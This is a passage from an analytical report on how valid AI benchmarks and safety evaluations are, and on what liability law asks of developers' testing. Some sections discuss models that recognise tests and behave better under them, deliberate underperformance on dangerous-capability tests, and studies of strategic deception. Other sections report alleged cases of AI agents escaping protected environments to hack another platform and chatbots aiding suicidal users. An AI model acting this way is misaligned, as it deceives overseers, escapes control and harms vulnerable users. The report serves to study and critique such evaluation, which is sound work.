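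In red teaming, experts try to make a model misbehave, for instance by tricking it into helping with a crime. One success proves that a failure is possible. A low success rate is weaker evidence of safety, because it depends on how hard the experts tried. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of working, independently of the others. A team that tries each forbidden request once will report a success rate of about 1%. A team that tries each request 100 times and counts any success will report

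1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Both teams tested the same model. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that researchers can compare such rates only if each is a valid measurement, and that using the same procedure for every model does not guarantee validity.

In a field trial, people use a model for a realistic task, and researchers compare their results with those of people working without it. A trial measures the outcome itself, so it comes closest to the criterion evidence that psychologists wanted from employers. Trials are also slow and expensive, so there are far fewer of them than benchmarks.

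### What a score is evidence of

Suppose the insurance company is considering using a language model to answer customers' questions about their claims. The developer reports that the model scored 90% on multiple-choice questions from insurance licensing exams. This is good evidence that the model would do well on other questions from those exams, but weaker evidence that it would answer customers correctly, because customers often describe their problems badly and don't provide a list of answers to choose from. It is even weaker evidence that the model understands insurance.

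In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) present a framework for judging whether a benchmark supports a claim. The evaluator starts with the claim and considers how far it goes beyond what the benchmark measured. The further it goes, the more evidence the evaluator looks for. They quote the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who wrote in 1955, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." A benchmark that fails as a measure of reasoning can therefore still support a more modest claim.

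When the claim is about something abstract, such as reasoning or bias, somebody also has to define it. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compare the problem to the one social scientists face when they measure democracy or ideology. They say machine learning researchers often go straight from a vague idea to a set of questions. They want an explicit definition in between, with a list of observable signs, so that people without technical training can criticise it. In their example of measuring text that demeans social groups, disabled people might point out that the definition omits text calling them "inspirational". For an employment test, the job analysis provides much of this definition.

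In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) checked how often benchmark makers provide any such support. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 that introduced a suitable benchmark for language models.

| What the paper does | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines what the benchmark measures | 78% |
| Presents evidence of construct validity | 53% |
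| Compares the benchmark with a more realistic setting | 31% |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

The reviewers used a lenient standard to reach 53%, counting papers that merely suggested their design reflected what users want. Albemarle's half-day study was better evidence than such a suggestion. The percentages are also approximate, since pairs of reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately. The review left out benchmarks that companies released without publishing them at a conference.

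Reusing existing material causes some of the weakness. About 38% of the benchmarks drew on human exams or other existing sources. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics contest that bans calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on those problems would not predict how it handles larger numbers. The contest is a reasonable sample of mathematics for people who will use a calculator at work, but a poor one for a model that may have to do the arithmetic itself.

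### A bias test that tracks reasoning

Psychologists usually check whether a test measures a construct by seeing whether it agrees with other tests of the same thing and differs from tests of other things. Desai, Truong and colleagues applied that check to AI in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026). They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, dropped eight that had technical problems or could no longer separate the models, and compared how the remaining 48 ranked the models.

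Reasoning benchmarks and knowledge benchmarks ranked the models similarly, so they may measure the same ability. But several safety benchmarks that were supposed to measure the same thing ranked the models quite differently. Desai and colleagues don't treat this as proof of bad design, because a word like "bias" covers several kinds of behaviour, and a model can show one without the others.

The most worrying result concerns BBQ, which is often the only bias benchmark that companies report for a new model. One of its questions says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons poorly. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. White's dexterity test had the same fault because it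 really measured reading. A company could improve its BBQ score by making a model better at reasoning without making it less biased.

Scoring method mattered too. Benchmarks that used another language model as the judge tended to agree with one another, whatever they were meant to measure. When both factors were analyzed together, a shared scoring format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. Some benchmarks did pass the check. Those measuring refusal of harmful requests and those measuring refusal of harmless ones gave nearly opposite rankings, as they should.

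*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) examines whether economic benchmarks, which are designed to resemble paid work, measure anything beyond general ability. It uses data from a public leaderboard with 421 model configurations and twelve benchmarks, four of them economic. One general factor accounted for about three quarters of the variation that the benchmarks shared, and the economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own. Several factors together did predict a model's economic scores slightly better than the general factor alone. But this advantage is fragile, because it disappeared with a different family of statistical methods and only 96 configurations had scores on all twelve benchmarks.

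More importantly, Zhu used scores on some benchmarks to predict scores on another, much as the police exam in *Washington v. Davis* may have predicted only scores on other written tests.

### Do scores predict results in use?

The clearest comparison between benchmarks and practice comes from biology. Leading models had outscored experts on benchmarks of laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, and governments worried that the models could help untrained people make a virus. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that stood in for making a virus. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

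Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the main sequence of tasks. Those numbers are too small to show that the models made no difference. The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant in the full sample. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that people with models were 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. Models that beat experts on the benchmarks did not turn novices into experts, but they may have helped somewhat.

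The same kind of help had a much larger measured effect on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to models raised novices' accuracy on biology questions and coding tasks from about 5% to over 17%. (The paper calls this 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is the ratio of the odds. Accuracy was about three and a half times as high.) Laboratory work also requires steady hands, sterile technique and weeks of persistence, which written questions do not test. The difference between the two results is consistent with poor content validity, although the studies also used different people and tasks.

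In programming, the test is closer to the job. SWE-bench Verified gives models real problem reports from open-source projects and checks their fixes with automated tests. Four maintainers of such projects reviewed fixes written by models released in 2024 and 2025. They would have accepted only about half of the fixes that passed the tests, even after an adjustment for how often they rejected fixes by human programmers. Some of their objections were about style, and the models had no chance to revise their work as a programmer would. The tests therefore measured fairly well whether models could fix a fault, but they were a poor guide to how much finished work the models would deliver.

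Broader collections of cases suggest the same thing but are harder to interpret. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) examines 28 deployments in education, healthcare and software engineering, and finds that systems with strong scores were often unreliable in use. People are more likely to write up a surprising failure than a routine success, so the 28 cases can't show how common the problem is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a medical study of over 300,000 real interactions, in which models with strong scores still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers. A hospital would want to know how often the models gave such answers and how often its own doctors make similar mistakes.

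### Why twelve models are not enough

A proper criterion study would collect benchmark scores for many models, measure how each performs in use, and calculate the correlation. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) attempts this for tests of common sense. It describes the link between scores and later usefulness as "relatively unmapped". One reason is that there are few models to study.

Suppose researchers find 12 models that insurers use to process claims, and the correlation between benchmark scores and accuracy on real claims is 0.60. For an employment test that would be an outstanding validity coefficient. To find the margin of error, a statistician converts the correlation to a scale on which chance variation is roughly normal:

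½ ln[(1 + 0.60) / (1 − 0.60)] ≈ 0.69

standard error = 1/√(12 − 3) ≈ 0.33

0.69 ± 1.96 × 0.33 gives about 0.04 to 1.35.

The 95% interval for the correlation runs from 0.04 to 0.87. A model in the top half on the benchmark has a 51% chance of being in the top half on real claims if the correlation is 0.04, and an 84% chance if it is 0.87.

Even this interval is too narrow, because it assumes that the 12 models are independent cases. A developer usually releases several versions of a model, trained on much the same data, and they tend to share strengths and faults. If the 12 models are equivalent to only eight independent ones, the interval widens to between −0.18 and 0.92, and the researchers can no longer rule out that the benchmark is useless. Desai and colleagues, whose 53 models came from only 31 families, allowed for this by resampling whole families when they calculated their margins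 of error.

Progress over time creates another difficulty. Newer models do better at almost everything, and in Zhu's data release date accounted for about half of the variation in general ability. Suppose date accounts for half of the variation in benchmark scores and half of the variation in accuracy on claims, and the two have nothing else in common. They will still have a correlation of

√0.50 × √0.50 = 0.50.

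This is the problem with combined groups that came up in *Melendez*. An insurer choosing among this month's models needs to know whether the benchmark distinguishes between models of the same age, and in this example it does not. As Zhu points out, adjusting for date also removes some real progress, because newer models are more capable.

Companies also tend to deploy only their better models, just as employers hire only some applicants. If the correlation across all models is 0.60 but the scores of deployed models vary half as much, the researchers should expect to find a correlation of about 0.35 among the deployed models.

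With 90 independent models, the interval around 0.60 would narrow to 0.45–0.72. A large insurer might have 90 clerks, but there are fewer than 90 independent developers of leading models. Researchers can instead study many people or tasks with a few models, as Hong and colleagues did. Such studies can show how useful those models are, but they can't establish that a benchmark will predict how useful the next model will be.

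### Leaked questions and fragile scores

Publishers kept employment tests secret because a dishonest applicant could sometimes get the questions in advance. Many AI benchmarks and their answers are public on the internet, where much of a language model's training text comes from, so a model can be trained on the answers without anyone intending to cheat. Outsiders often can't check whether this has happened. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that it is often unclear how far a model's training data overlaps with a benchmark, which makes the score hard to trust.

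OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* gives a recent example. The company had concluded that SWE-bench Verified was no longer informative, partly because of leaked material, and encouraged others to switch to a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. In eight months, the best models' pass rate on the new benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI then audited those tasks, estimated that about 30% were broken, and withdrew its recommendation.

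Some broken tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions for lacking details that the instructions never mentioned. Others had tests that accepted incomplete solutions. If 30% of the tasks are broken, then a model that passes 80% must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks, even if it solved every sound one. Some of those passes could come from lenient tests, and others from good guesses or memory of the original code, but the score alone doesn't show which. OpenAI has a stake in this finding because its own models compete on the benchmark, but five engineers also reviewed each suspect task, and they judged more tasks broken than the company's automated process did.

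*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined whether 60 benchmarks had become saturated, meaning that the top five models' scores were too close to tell apart. Nearly half had, and older benchmarks were more likely to be saturated. Keeping test questions private, which ought to help, made no clear difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study could hardly have detected a benefit. The "nearly half" figure is also sensitive to how the researchers measured uncertainty. When they used each benchmark's full number of questions in the calculation, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category, although their ranking by saturation changed little.

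Small changes in wording are another source of error. A person who knows the answer to a question will usually still know it if an examiner rephrases the instructions, but a model's answers can change. Desai and colleagues compared some of their rankings with those from an earlier project that had shown models a few worked examples before each question. On ten benchmarks the rankings mostly agreed, with an average correlation of 0.74. On four that required answers in an exact format, the average was 0.25. These figures are rough because the two projects had only three models in common. A correlation of 0.25 between two sittings would make an employment test too unreliable to use.

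### When a model can recognise the test

Applicants know when they are taking a test. That does little harm to a test of ability, because people try their best, but it weakens any test of how they normally behave. A model that could recognise an evaluation would cause the same problem, and it would be more serious because developers use evaluations to decide whether a model is safe to release.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the situations that would tempt it, but recognises 80% of test situations and behaves well in all of those. The evaluation will find misbehaviour in only

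0.20 × 5% = 1%

of cases. Running more tests of the same kind will produce a more precise estimate of the wrong number. The error could also run the other way if a model deliberately did badly on a test of dangerous abilities.

It is unclear how well models can recognise a test. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) used Salaudeen's framework to grade 19 studies of behaviour that could make AI hard to control. Some of the evidence concerned situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, which it would need to recognise a test. They rated this evidence as leaning against models having such awareness, mainly because the best-designed study pointed that way. But the rating changed with how strictly they scored the studies, and most tests of self-knowledge could not distinguish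 awareness from memorised text. The studies also covered only models available by mid-2025, so they are a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

The evidence that models deceive people strategically was broader and included several independent demonstrations, but it came from artificial situations. None of the 19 studies was rated highly on whether its results would hold in real use. Uuk and colleagues think that evidence from real use may be impossible to obtain responsibly for the most dangerous behaviour. The Army Air Forces could check its wartime tests by training pilots regardless of their scores, but nobody should release a model that might escape human control to check whether an evaluation had predicted the escape.

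### Results that expire

Psychologists could rely on decades-old studies because people and jobs change slowly, but an AI evaluation can be out of date by the time it is published. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, by which time developers had released newer models. Poor results from the older models are weak evidence that the newer ones are harmless.

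Findings about a benchmark may stay valid longer than findings about a model. Desai and colleagues repeated their analysis separately for models released before and after October 2024 and reached similar conclusions. If BBQ measured reasoning in both periods, it probably still does.

### Do psychologists' concepts fit machines?

Some researchers doubt that methods designed for people will work on machines. A 2025 paper is titled *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*. An exam for insurance agents can be short because examiners can assume that almost anyone who passes can also read a letter, remember a customer's name and notice an absurd answer. A language model might pass the same exam and fail at any of these. Wallach and colleagues cite evidence that models' scores on mathematical problems depend partly on how often particular numbers appear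 in their training data, which nobody would expect of a person who understood the method.

The statistics may not apply to AI models either. Psychologists discovered general mental ability by testing large numbers of separate people. A general factor across AI models could arise partly because newer models have more of everything.

Wallach and colleagues reply that they want to borrow the process of validation, not the tests. They warn against giving models exams designed for people without checking what the scores mean. On this view, the odd results support the method, because a psychologist's technique exposed the fault in BBQ.

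*AI Psychometrics* (2026) gave four models a standard questionnaire about accepting new technology and found that their answers generally met four criteria psychologists use to check validity. But the models had learned from text that people wrote, so they could reproduce the pattern of people's answers without having the attitudes behind them. The models, which included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, were also several generations old.

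The reply works better for some kinds of evidence than for others. Construct evidence depends on a theory of how an ability relates to other abilities and to behaviour, which psychologists call a nomological network. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) treats such a theory as essential, and Salaudeen and colleagues say that AI research does not have one yet. Content and criterion evidence depend much less on such a theory. If benchmark scores reliably predicted how many claims a model would process correctly, the insurance company could use them without settling whether machines reason.

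## What do current liability rules ask of AI developers' testing?

No court appears to have ruled yet on whether a developer tested a general AI model well enough before releasing it. When one does, the developer will probably start from a stronger position than Duke Power did, because a person harmed by a chatbot must usually prove that the developer did something wrong.

### Who has to prove what

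An injured person can bring several kinds of claim under American law. The details vary by state, and the table uses California's rules because many of the leading suits are there.

| Claim | What the person suing must prove | What the other side must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Title VII, for comparison | A selection procedure has adverse impact | The procedure is job-related |
| Negligence | The developer did not take reasonable care, and this caused the harm | Nothing, unless it raises a defence |
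| Defective design, judged by users' expectations | The product was less safe than an ordinary user would expect, and this caused the harm | Nothing, unless it raises a defence |
| Defective design, judged by risks and benefits | The design caused the harm | The design's benefits outweigh its risks |
| Inadequate warning | The developer did not warn properly of a risk that experts knew or could have known about, and this caused the harm | Nothing, unless it raises a defence |
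| Breach of a statutory duty | The developer broke a law meant to prevent this kind of harm, and the breach caused it | It acted reasonably in trying to comply |

Testing matters most directly in a negligence claim. Judges often compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would probably have prevented. Judge Learned Hand wrote this as a formula in 1947, under which it is careless to omit a precaution if

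B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the harm. If $2 million of extra testing would have removed a 5% chance of $100 million in harm, then P × L is $5 million and the developer should have paid for the testing. A developer can't escape by showing that its competitors tested just as little. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand held tugboat owners responsible for not carrying radios, although few tugs had them. The person suing still has to show that better testing would have revealed the danger and that the developer would then have prevented the harm.

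Product liability concerns the product itself, so a careful developer can still lose a case. The fourth row of the table comes from *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), in which the California Supreme Court shifted the burden of proof to the manufacturer once an injured person shows that the design caused the harm. This rule is the closest equivalent to *Griggs*. The court reasoned that most evidence about a design's risks and benefits is technical and that the manufacturer has it.

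Many other states instead require the injured person to show that a reasonable alternative design existed. A rejected job applicant has to show an alternative only after the employer has justified its test. A reasonable alternative is hard to prove for a language model, because an outsider can't retrain the model to find out whether a safer version would have been as useful. But the alternative doesn't have to be a new model. The parents of a teenager who died after long conversations with ChatGPT point out that it already refused requests for copyrighted books and ended those exchanges. They argue that OpenAI could have had it do the same for conversations about suicide.

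### The suits against chatbot developers

Developers first argued that a chatbot is not a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot on the Character.AI app. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida treated the app as a product only where the alleged defect came from its design, not from ideas or expressions within it, according to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product*.

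Developers now dispute which side of that line a claim falls on. In May 2026, Google asked a court to dismiss a suit over the suicide of a man who used its Gemini chatbot, arguing that the complaints about design were actually about what the chatbot wrote (MLex, *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide*, 2026). Google has a point, since a chatbot harms users through its words. But letting conversations about suicide continue for hours is a design choice, whatever the chatbot writes.

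*Garcia* will not establish what testing liability law requires of AI developers, because Character.AI and Google agreed in principle in January 2026 to settle it and several similar suits (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). The judge had decided only that the case could go ahead, so no jury heard evidence about how the app was tested.

The largest group of cases is now in San Francisco. In February 2026 a judge granted a request to coordinate twelve suits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge was assigned, as MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports. Of eight suits described in the request, five concern deaths and four include a claim that OpenAI broke a statutory duty, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).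 More suits have followed. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported that the families were still learning whether the law could hold the company responsible.

### A score of 100% and a score of 73.5%

One of these cases, *Raine v. OpenAI*, is the clearest example so far of a developer's own evaluation being used against it. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son Adam, who had used ChatGPT running on GPT-4o.

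When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it published a report on its safety tests that also gave results for GPT-4o. The Raines cite these results in their *First Amended Complaint*. They say that GPT-4o scored 100% on requests for self-harm instructions when OpenAI asked it one question at a time, but 73.5% in conversations with several exchanges. The family argues that OpenAI designed GPT-4o for long conversations but tested its safety almost entirely with single questions.

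This is a good argument about content validity, because Adam's conversations went on for months. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions".

The 73.5% figure comes from a test published four months after Adam died and fifteen months after GPT-4o's release, so it can't show by itself that OpenAI knew of the weakness when it released the model. It does show that a test of this kind could find the weakness, which is useful in a negligence case because negligence also depends on what a reasonable developer would have discovered. The figure doesn't mean that 26.5% of real conversations about self-harm went wrong, since developers often fill such tests with difficult cases.

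The Raines also allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week to release GPT-4o a day before a Google event. If they can prove it, a jury could find the company careless without deciding which benchmark was valid.

Records from ordinary use may matter as much as tests. According to the original complaint, as summarised in *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025), OpenAI's monitoring software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with over 90% confidence, but gave his last photograph, of a noose, a risk score of 0%. The family can use the flagged messages to argue that OpenAI had been warned, and the 0% score to argue that its detector was defective.

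OpenAI denies liability, and in its formal answer it argued that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had pointed him to crisis resources more than 100 times, according to AllMind's *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. It also defended its mental-health testing. Causation may be the hardest issue for the family, because a low benchmark score can't establish why one person died.

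### States and outside benchmarks

State attorneys general don't usually have to prove that a product caused a particular injury. On 14 October 2026, eight of them sued OpenAI, mainly alleging that it had claimed its products were safe when they were not. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states also accuse the company of rushing from one release to the next with too little safety testing. In a deception case, a bad internal test result matters because it contradicts what the company told the public. A developer can reduce the risk of such a contradiction by testing more, but it can also do so by making weaker claims about safety.

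Iowa added a separate claim over how OpenAI tested autonomous agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. The states cite OpenAI's admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Employers never faced this problem with written exams, which could not damage another company's computers even if they were badly run.

In *Emma v. Google*, filed in November 2026, a North Carolina family alleges that Gemini, which their 13-year-old daughter used on a school laptop, helped her plan her suicide. She survived. The family cites an evaluation from outside Google, the nonprofit child safety benchmark KORA. According to Bot Mutiny's *Parents Sue Google Over Gemini on School Chromebook* (2026), the family says that on this benchmark Gemini 3 Flash scored 33% lower on safety than its predecessor and handled teenagers' mental health problems appropriately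 7% of the time.

The family also says that Google's leaders knew the model was dangerous when they released it in December 2025, according to the lawyers' account in EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026). KORA's published results are weak support for this claim because Google could not have read them before the release. Herlin's *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* presented them after a survey published in February 2026. The family will need Google's internal results or messages.

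### Would a judge admit a benchmark result?

Before a jury hears an expert explain a benchmark, the judge has to decide whether the expert's method is reliable. Federal judges follow *Daubert* and Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. Since December 2023, the rule has stated explicitly that the side offering an expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets the rule's requirements. Judges commonly ask whether the method can be tested, whether other experts have reviewed it, how often it errs, whether standards control its use and whether it is widely accepted in its field.

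In KORA's method, one AI system plays a child and another grades the chatbot's replies. A court would want to know whether the simulated children write like real ones, and how often the AI grader agrees with child psychologists who read the same conversations. If the grader and the psychologists disagree in a third of cases, a score of 7% could be badly wrong.

Even a reliable test result has to fit the facts of the case. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court let judges exclude an expert's opinion when there is "too great an analytical gap" between the data and the conclusion. Emma used Gemini through a feature of Google Search, which may have its own instructions and filters, so a test of the underlying model may not describe the product she used. KORA evaluates finished apps separately, but with only four conversations per app on each of 26 risks. An app that mishandled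 half of conversations about one risk would still pass all four about one time in 16.

A developer's own results are easier for the other side to use. A published safety report is the company's own statement, so the usual rule against second-hand evidence does not exclude it. A company that told customers its benchmark showed a model was safe will struggle to convince a jury that the benchmark means nothing. Good scores that a developer offers in its defence face the same scrutiny. A perfect score on single questions is weak evidence in a case about months of conversation, much as Albemarle's study of senior workers was weak evidence about its applicants.

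The San Francisco cases will follow California's rules. In *Sargon* (2012) the state's supreme court told trial judges to exclude speculative expert opinion, so the result should often be similar. A federal court could reach these questions first in *Lyons v. OpenAI*, a suit over a murder and suicide. In April 2026 the judge refused to pause or dismiss it in favour of a parallel state case, according to Courthouse News.

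### Laws that mention testing

Courts apply negligence and product liability after someone is hurt. Several newer laws set duties in advance.

| Law | What it requires | Who enforces it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Makers of the most powerful models must evaluate them by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests, and document this | European Commission | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
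| EU Product Liability Directive, revised | No particular test, but courts can order companies to disclose evidence | Injured people, in national courts | Due to apply to products sold from 9 December 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers must publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risk | State attorney general | In force since January 2026 |
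| New York's RAISE Act | Duties close to SB 53's, as amended | State attorney general | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| California's companion chatbot law | Operators must have a procedure for users who mention suicide, and measure suicidal thinking by evidence-based methods | Injured people | In force since January 2026 |

The AI Act is the strictest of these rules. The Commission can demand a developer's test records, evaluate the model, restrict its sale and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duty to test applies whether or not anyone is harmed or results differ between groups, so it covers useless tests that Title VII allows. But the Act does not specify how well an evaluation must predict a model's behaviour in use.

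SB 53 leaves more to the developer. Each company must write, publish and follow its own framework, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, so a company that promises little has few obligations to break. The law covers only catastrophes, defined as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. It would therefore be hard to use SB 53 to show that OpenAI broke a statutory duty to one user. The companion chatbot law is a better fit, and Emma's family relies on it.

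The revised Product Liability Directive may do most for injured people, because it deals with who holds the evidence. A claim would proceed roughly like this:

1. The injured person presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible.
2. The court can then order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, which could include its evaluations, while protecting trade secrets.
3. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It does the same if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
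4. The developer can try to rebut the presumption.

The injured person still has the burden of proof in principle. But if the case is too technically complex to prove in the ordinary way, the court can presume a defect or causation that the person has shown to be likely. The applicants suing Workday, who have not been able to see its bias tests, have no comparable presumption.

American state laws are under threat from the federal government. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In an executive order that December, President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked his advisers to draft a federal law to replace them. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and Congress does not appear to have passed an override by early December 2026. An override that displaced only AI statutes would end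 SB 53 but would not affect the ChatGPT suits. One that also barred negligence and product claims would remove most of the legal pressure on developers to test.

### When testing creates evidence

Plaintiffs may use a developer's own test results as evidence against it. This happened to Ford with the Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could rupture when another car hit it from behind. Ford's crash tests had revealed the weakness. In *Grimshaw v. Ford* (1981), a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages, partly because managers knew the results and sold the car anyway.

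Failing to test also carries legal risk. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), the Fifth Circuit held asbestos manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field and said they had a duty to test their products. There was evidence that none of them had ever studied how their insulation affected the workers who installed it. The European directive takes a similar approach. It lets a company argue that science could not have revealed a defect at the time, but this defense depends on what anyone could have known, regardless of what the company itself had found out.

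It is hard to prove what a developer that did not test its model should have known. Doctors had studied asbestos for decades before *Borel*, so the workers could show what the manufacturers would have found had they looked, but a new AI model has no such literature. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has already argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

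The *Raine* case shows how quickly a disclosure can become evidence. OpenAI published its comparison of GPT-4o and GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and the family's complaint cited it 19 days later. The comparison was useful for judging whether the new model was safer, but a cautious lawyer might advise leaving the old model out next time. Evidence rules give only partial protection. To avoid discouraging repairs, courts won't let someone prove negligence by showing that a company fixed its product after an accident. Many courts don't extend this rule to tests or investigations carried out after the accident, and California doesn't apply it to strict product liability.

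### Comparing the remedies

An invented example shows how liability can discourage testing. A chatbot has a hidden fault that will do $40 million of harm. If the developer never tests for it, the people harmed have a 25% chance of winning in court. If the developer tests, finds the fault and repairs it only partly, the harm falls to $20 million, but the test record raises their chance of winning to 80%. Assuming damages equal the harm, and leaving aside the cost of testing and repair, the developer's expected payments are $10 million if it doesn't test and $16 million if it does.

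| Rule | Never tests | Tests and halves the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Courts can use the test results | $10 million | $16 million |
| The results are privileged | $10 million | $5 million |
| Courts treat not testing as careless, which also gives an 80% chance of winning | $32 million | $16 million |
| A safe harbour protects developers that test and make repairs | $10 million | Nothing |

In the first row, the developer that prevented half the harm pays more. A complete repair would avoid this by leaving no harm, but developers can seldom fully remove a fault from a language model. Testing is the cheaper choice under each of the other three rules. For the remaining $20 million of harm, the injured people recover a quarter on average under privilege, four-fifths under a duty to test and nothing under the safe harbour.

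**Privilege** has a precedent in lending. Since 1996, federal law has protected the results of tests that lenders run on themselves to look for discrimination, if they act to correct what they find. A lender must still disclose that it ran a test and how, and it loses the protection if it uses the results in its own defence. Attorney-client privilege has looser conditions and can protect a bad result even if the company does nothing about it. Courts have been reluctant to create such protections. In *University of Pennsylvania v. EEOC* (1990), the Supreme Court refused to let a university withhold its confidential reviews of a professor who alleged discrimination. For AI, privilege would probably encourage more candid testing, but it could also have kept the 73.5% figure out of court if OpenAI had not published it.

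Safe harbours reward a developer for meeting a standard. Texas has had a limited one since January 2026. A company that discovers a violation of the state's AI law through its own testing, including attempts to make the system misbehave, can use that discovery as a defence against the attorney general. The defence does not stop an injured person from suing under ordinary negligence law. The value of a safe harbour depends on its standard. If a developer qualifies by publishing scores on a named benchmark, it has a reason to improve those scores but little reason to look for problems the benchmark misses.

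Where testing is mandatory, as under the AI Act, a developer cannot choose not to test. It still decides how rigorous its tests are, so a developer that fears a bad result can run a weak test. A regulator can counter this by running its own evaluations, but only if it employs people who can do so. Meeting a legal minimum does not usually protect a company from a negligence claim, so a developer that passes a required test may still have to explain why it did no further testing.

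Insurers could set testing requirements without any new law, because they lose money when a test fails to predict harm. So far, many have preferred to avoid the risk. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude claims arising from generative AI. Some specialists do sell cover. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering policies through the Lloyd's market that pay when an AI tool performs worse than it did in an initial assessment, for example if its accuracy drops from 95% to 85%. That gives the insurer a reason to check the first figure carefully, but it does less to encourage testing for rare and severe harms, which are hard to price because there are few past claims. Applicants for insurance also generally have to disclose serious risks they know about. A developer that has found a danger may therefore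 pay more than one that never looked, unless the insurer runs the test itself before quoting a price.

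## Which patterns from employment testing should carry over to AI?

A general AI system corresponds to an employment test, and its safety evaluations correspond to the study that validates the test. The analogy is easy to get wrong because "test" means different things in the two fields. In *Griggs*, the workers blamed the Wonderlic test for keeping them out of better jobs, and Duke Power could have defended it with a validation study. In *Raine*, the parents blame a chatbot for their son's death, and OpenAI's safety evaluations are evidence of how careful the company was.

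| | Employment testing | General AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| What people blame for the harm | The test | The AI system |
| Who has to answer for it | The employer | Usually the developer |
| Evidence for the defence | A validation study | An evaluation |
| A common fault in that evidence | The criterion is a poor measure of the work | The benchmark is a poor guide to behaviour in use |

Hutchinson and Mitchell instead compare a test's questions to a model's input features, so the model itself corresponds to the test. This comparison fits software that scores people, such as a lender's model or a hiring tool, but a general chatbot is more often what is being tested.

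A recent lawsuit shows where the analogy holds and where it fails. In November 2026, advocacy groups sued five leading developers to halt development, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with an account of how hundreds of AI agents escaped from supposedly protected environments at OpenAI in July and hacked another company's platform. The groups blame the product, as the analogy suggests. But the agents escaped from test environments, so the evaluation is part of the alleged harm as well as possible evidence for the defence.

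With the analogy fixed, six patterns from employment testing are worth checking against what AI developers and lawmakers have done so far.

### Measuring what triggers a lawsuit

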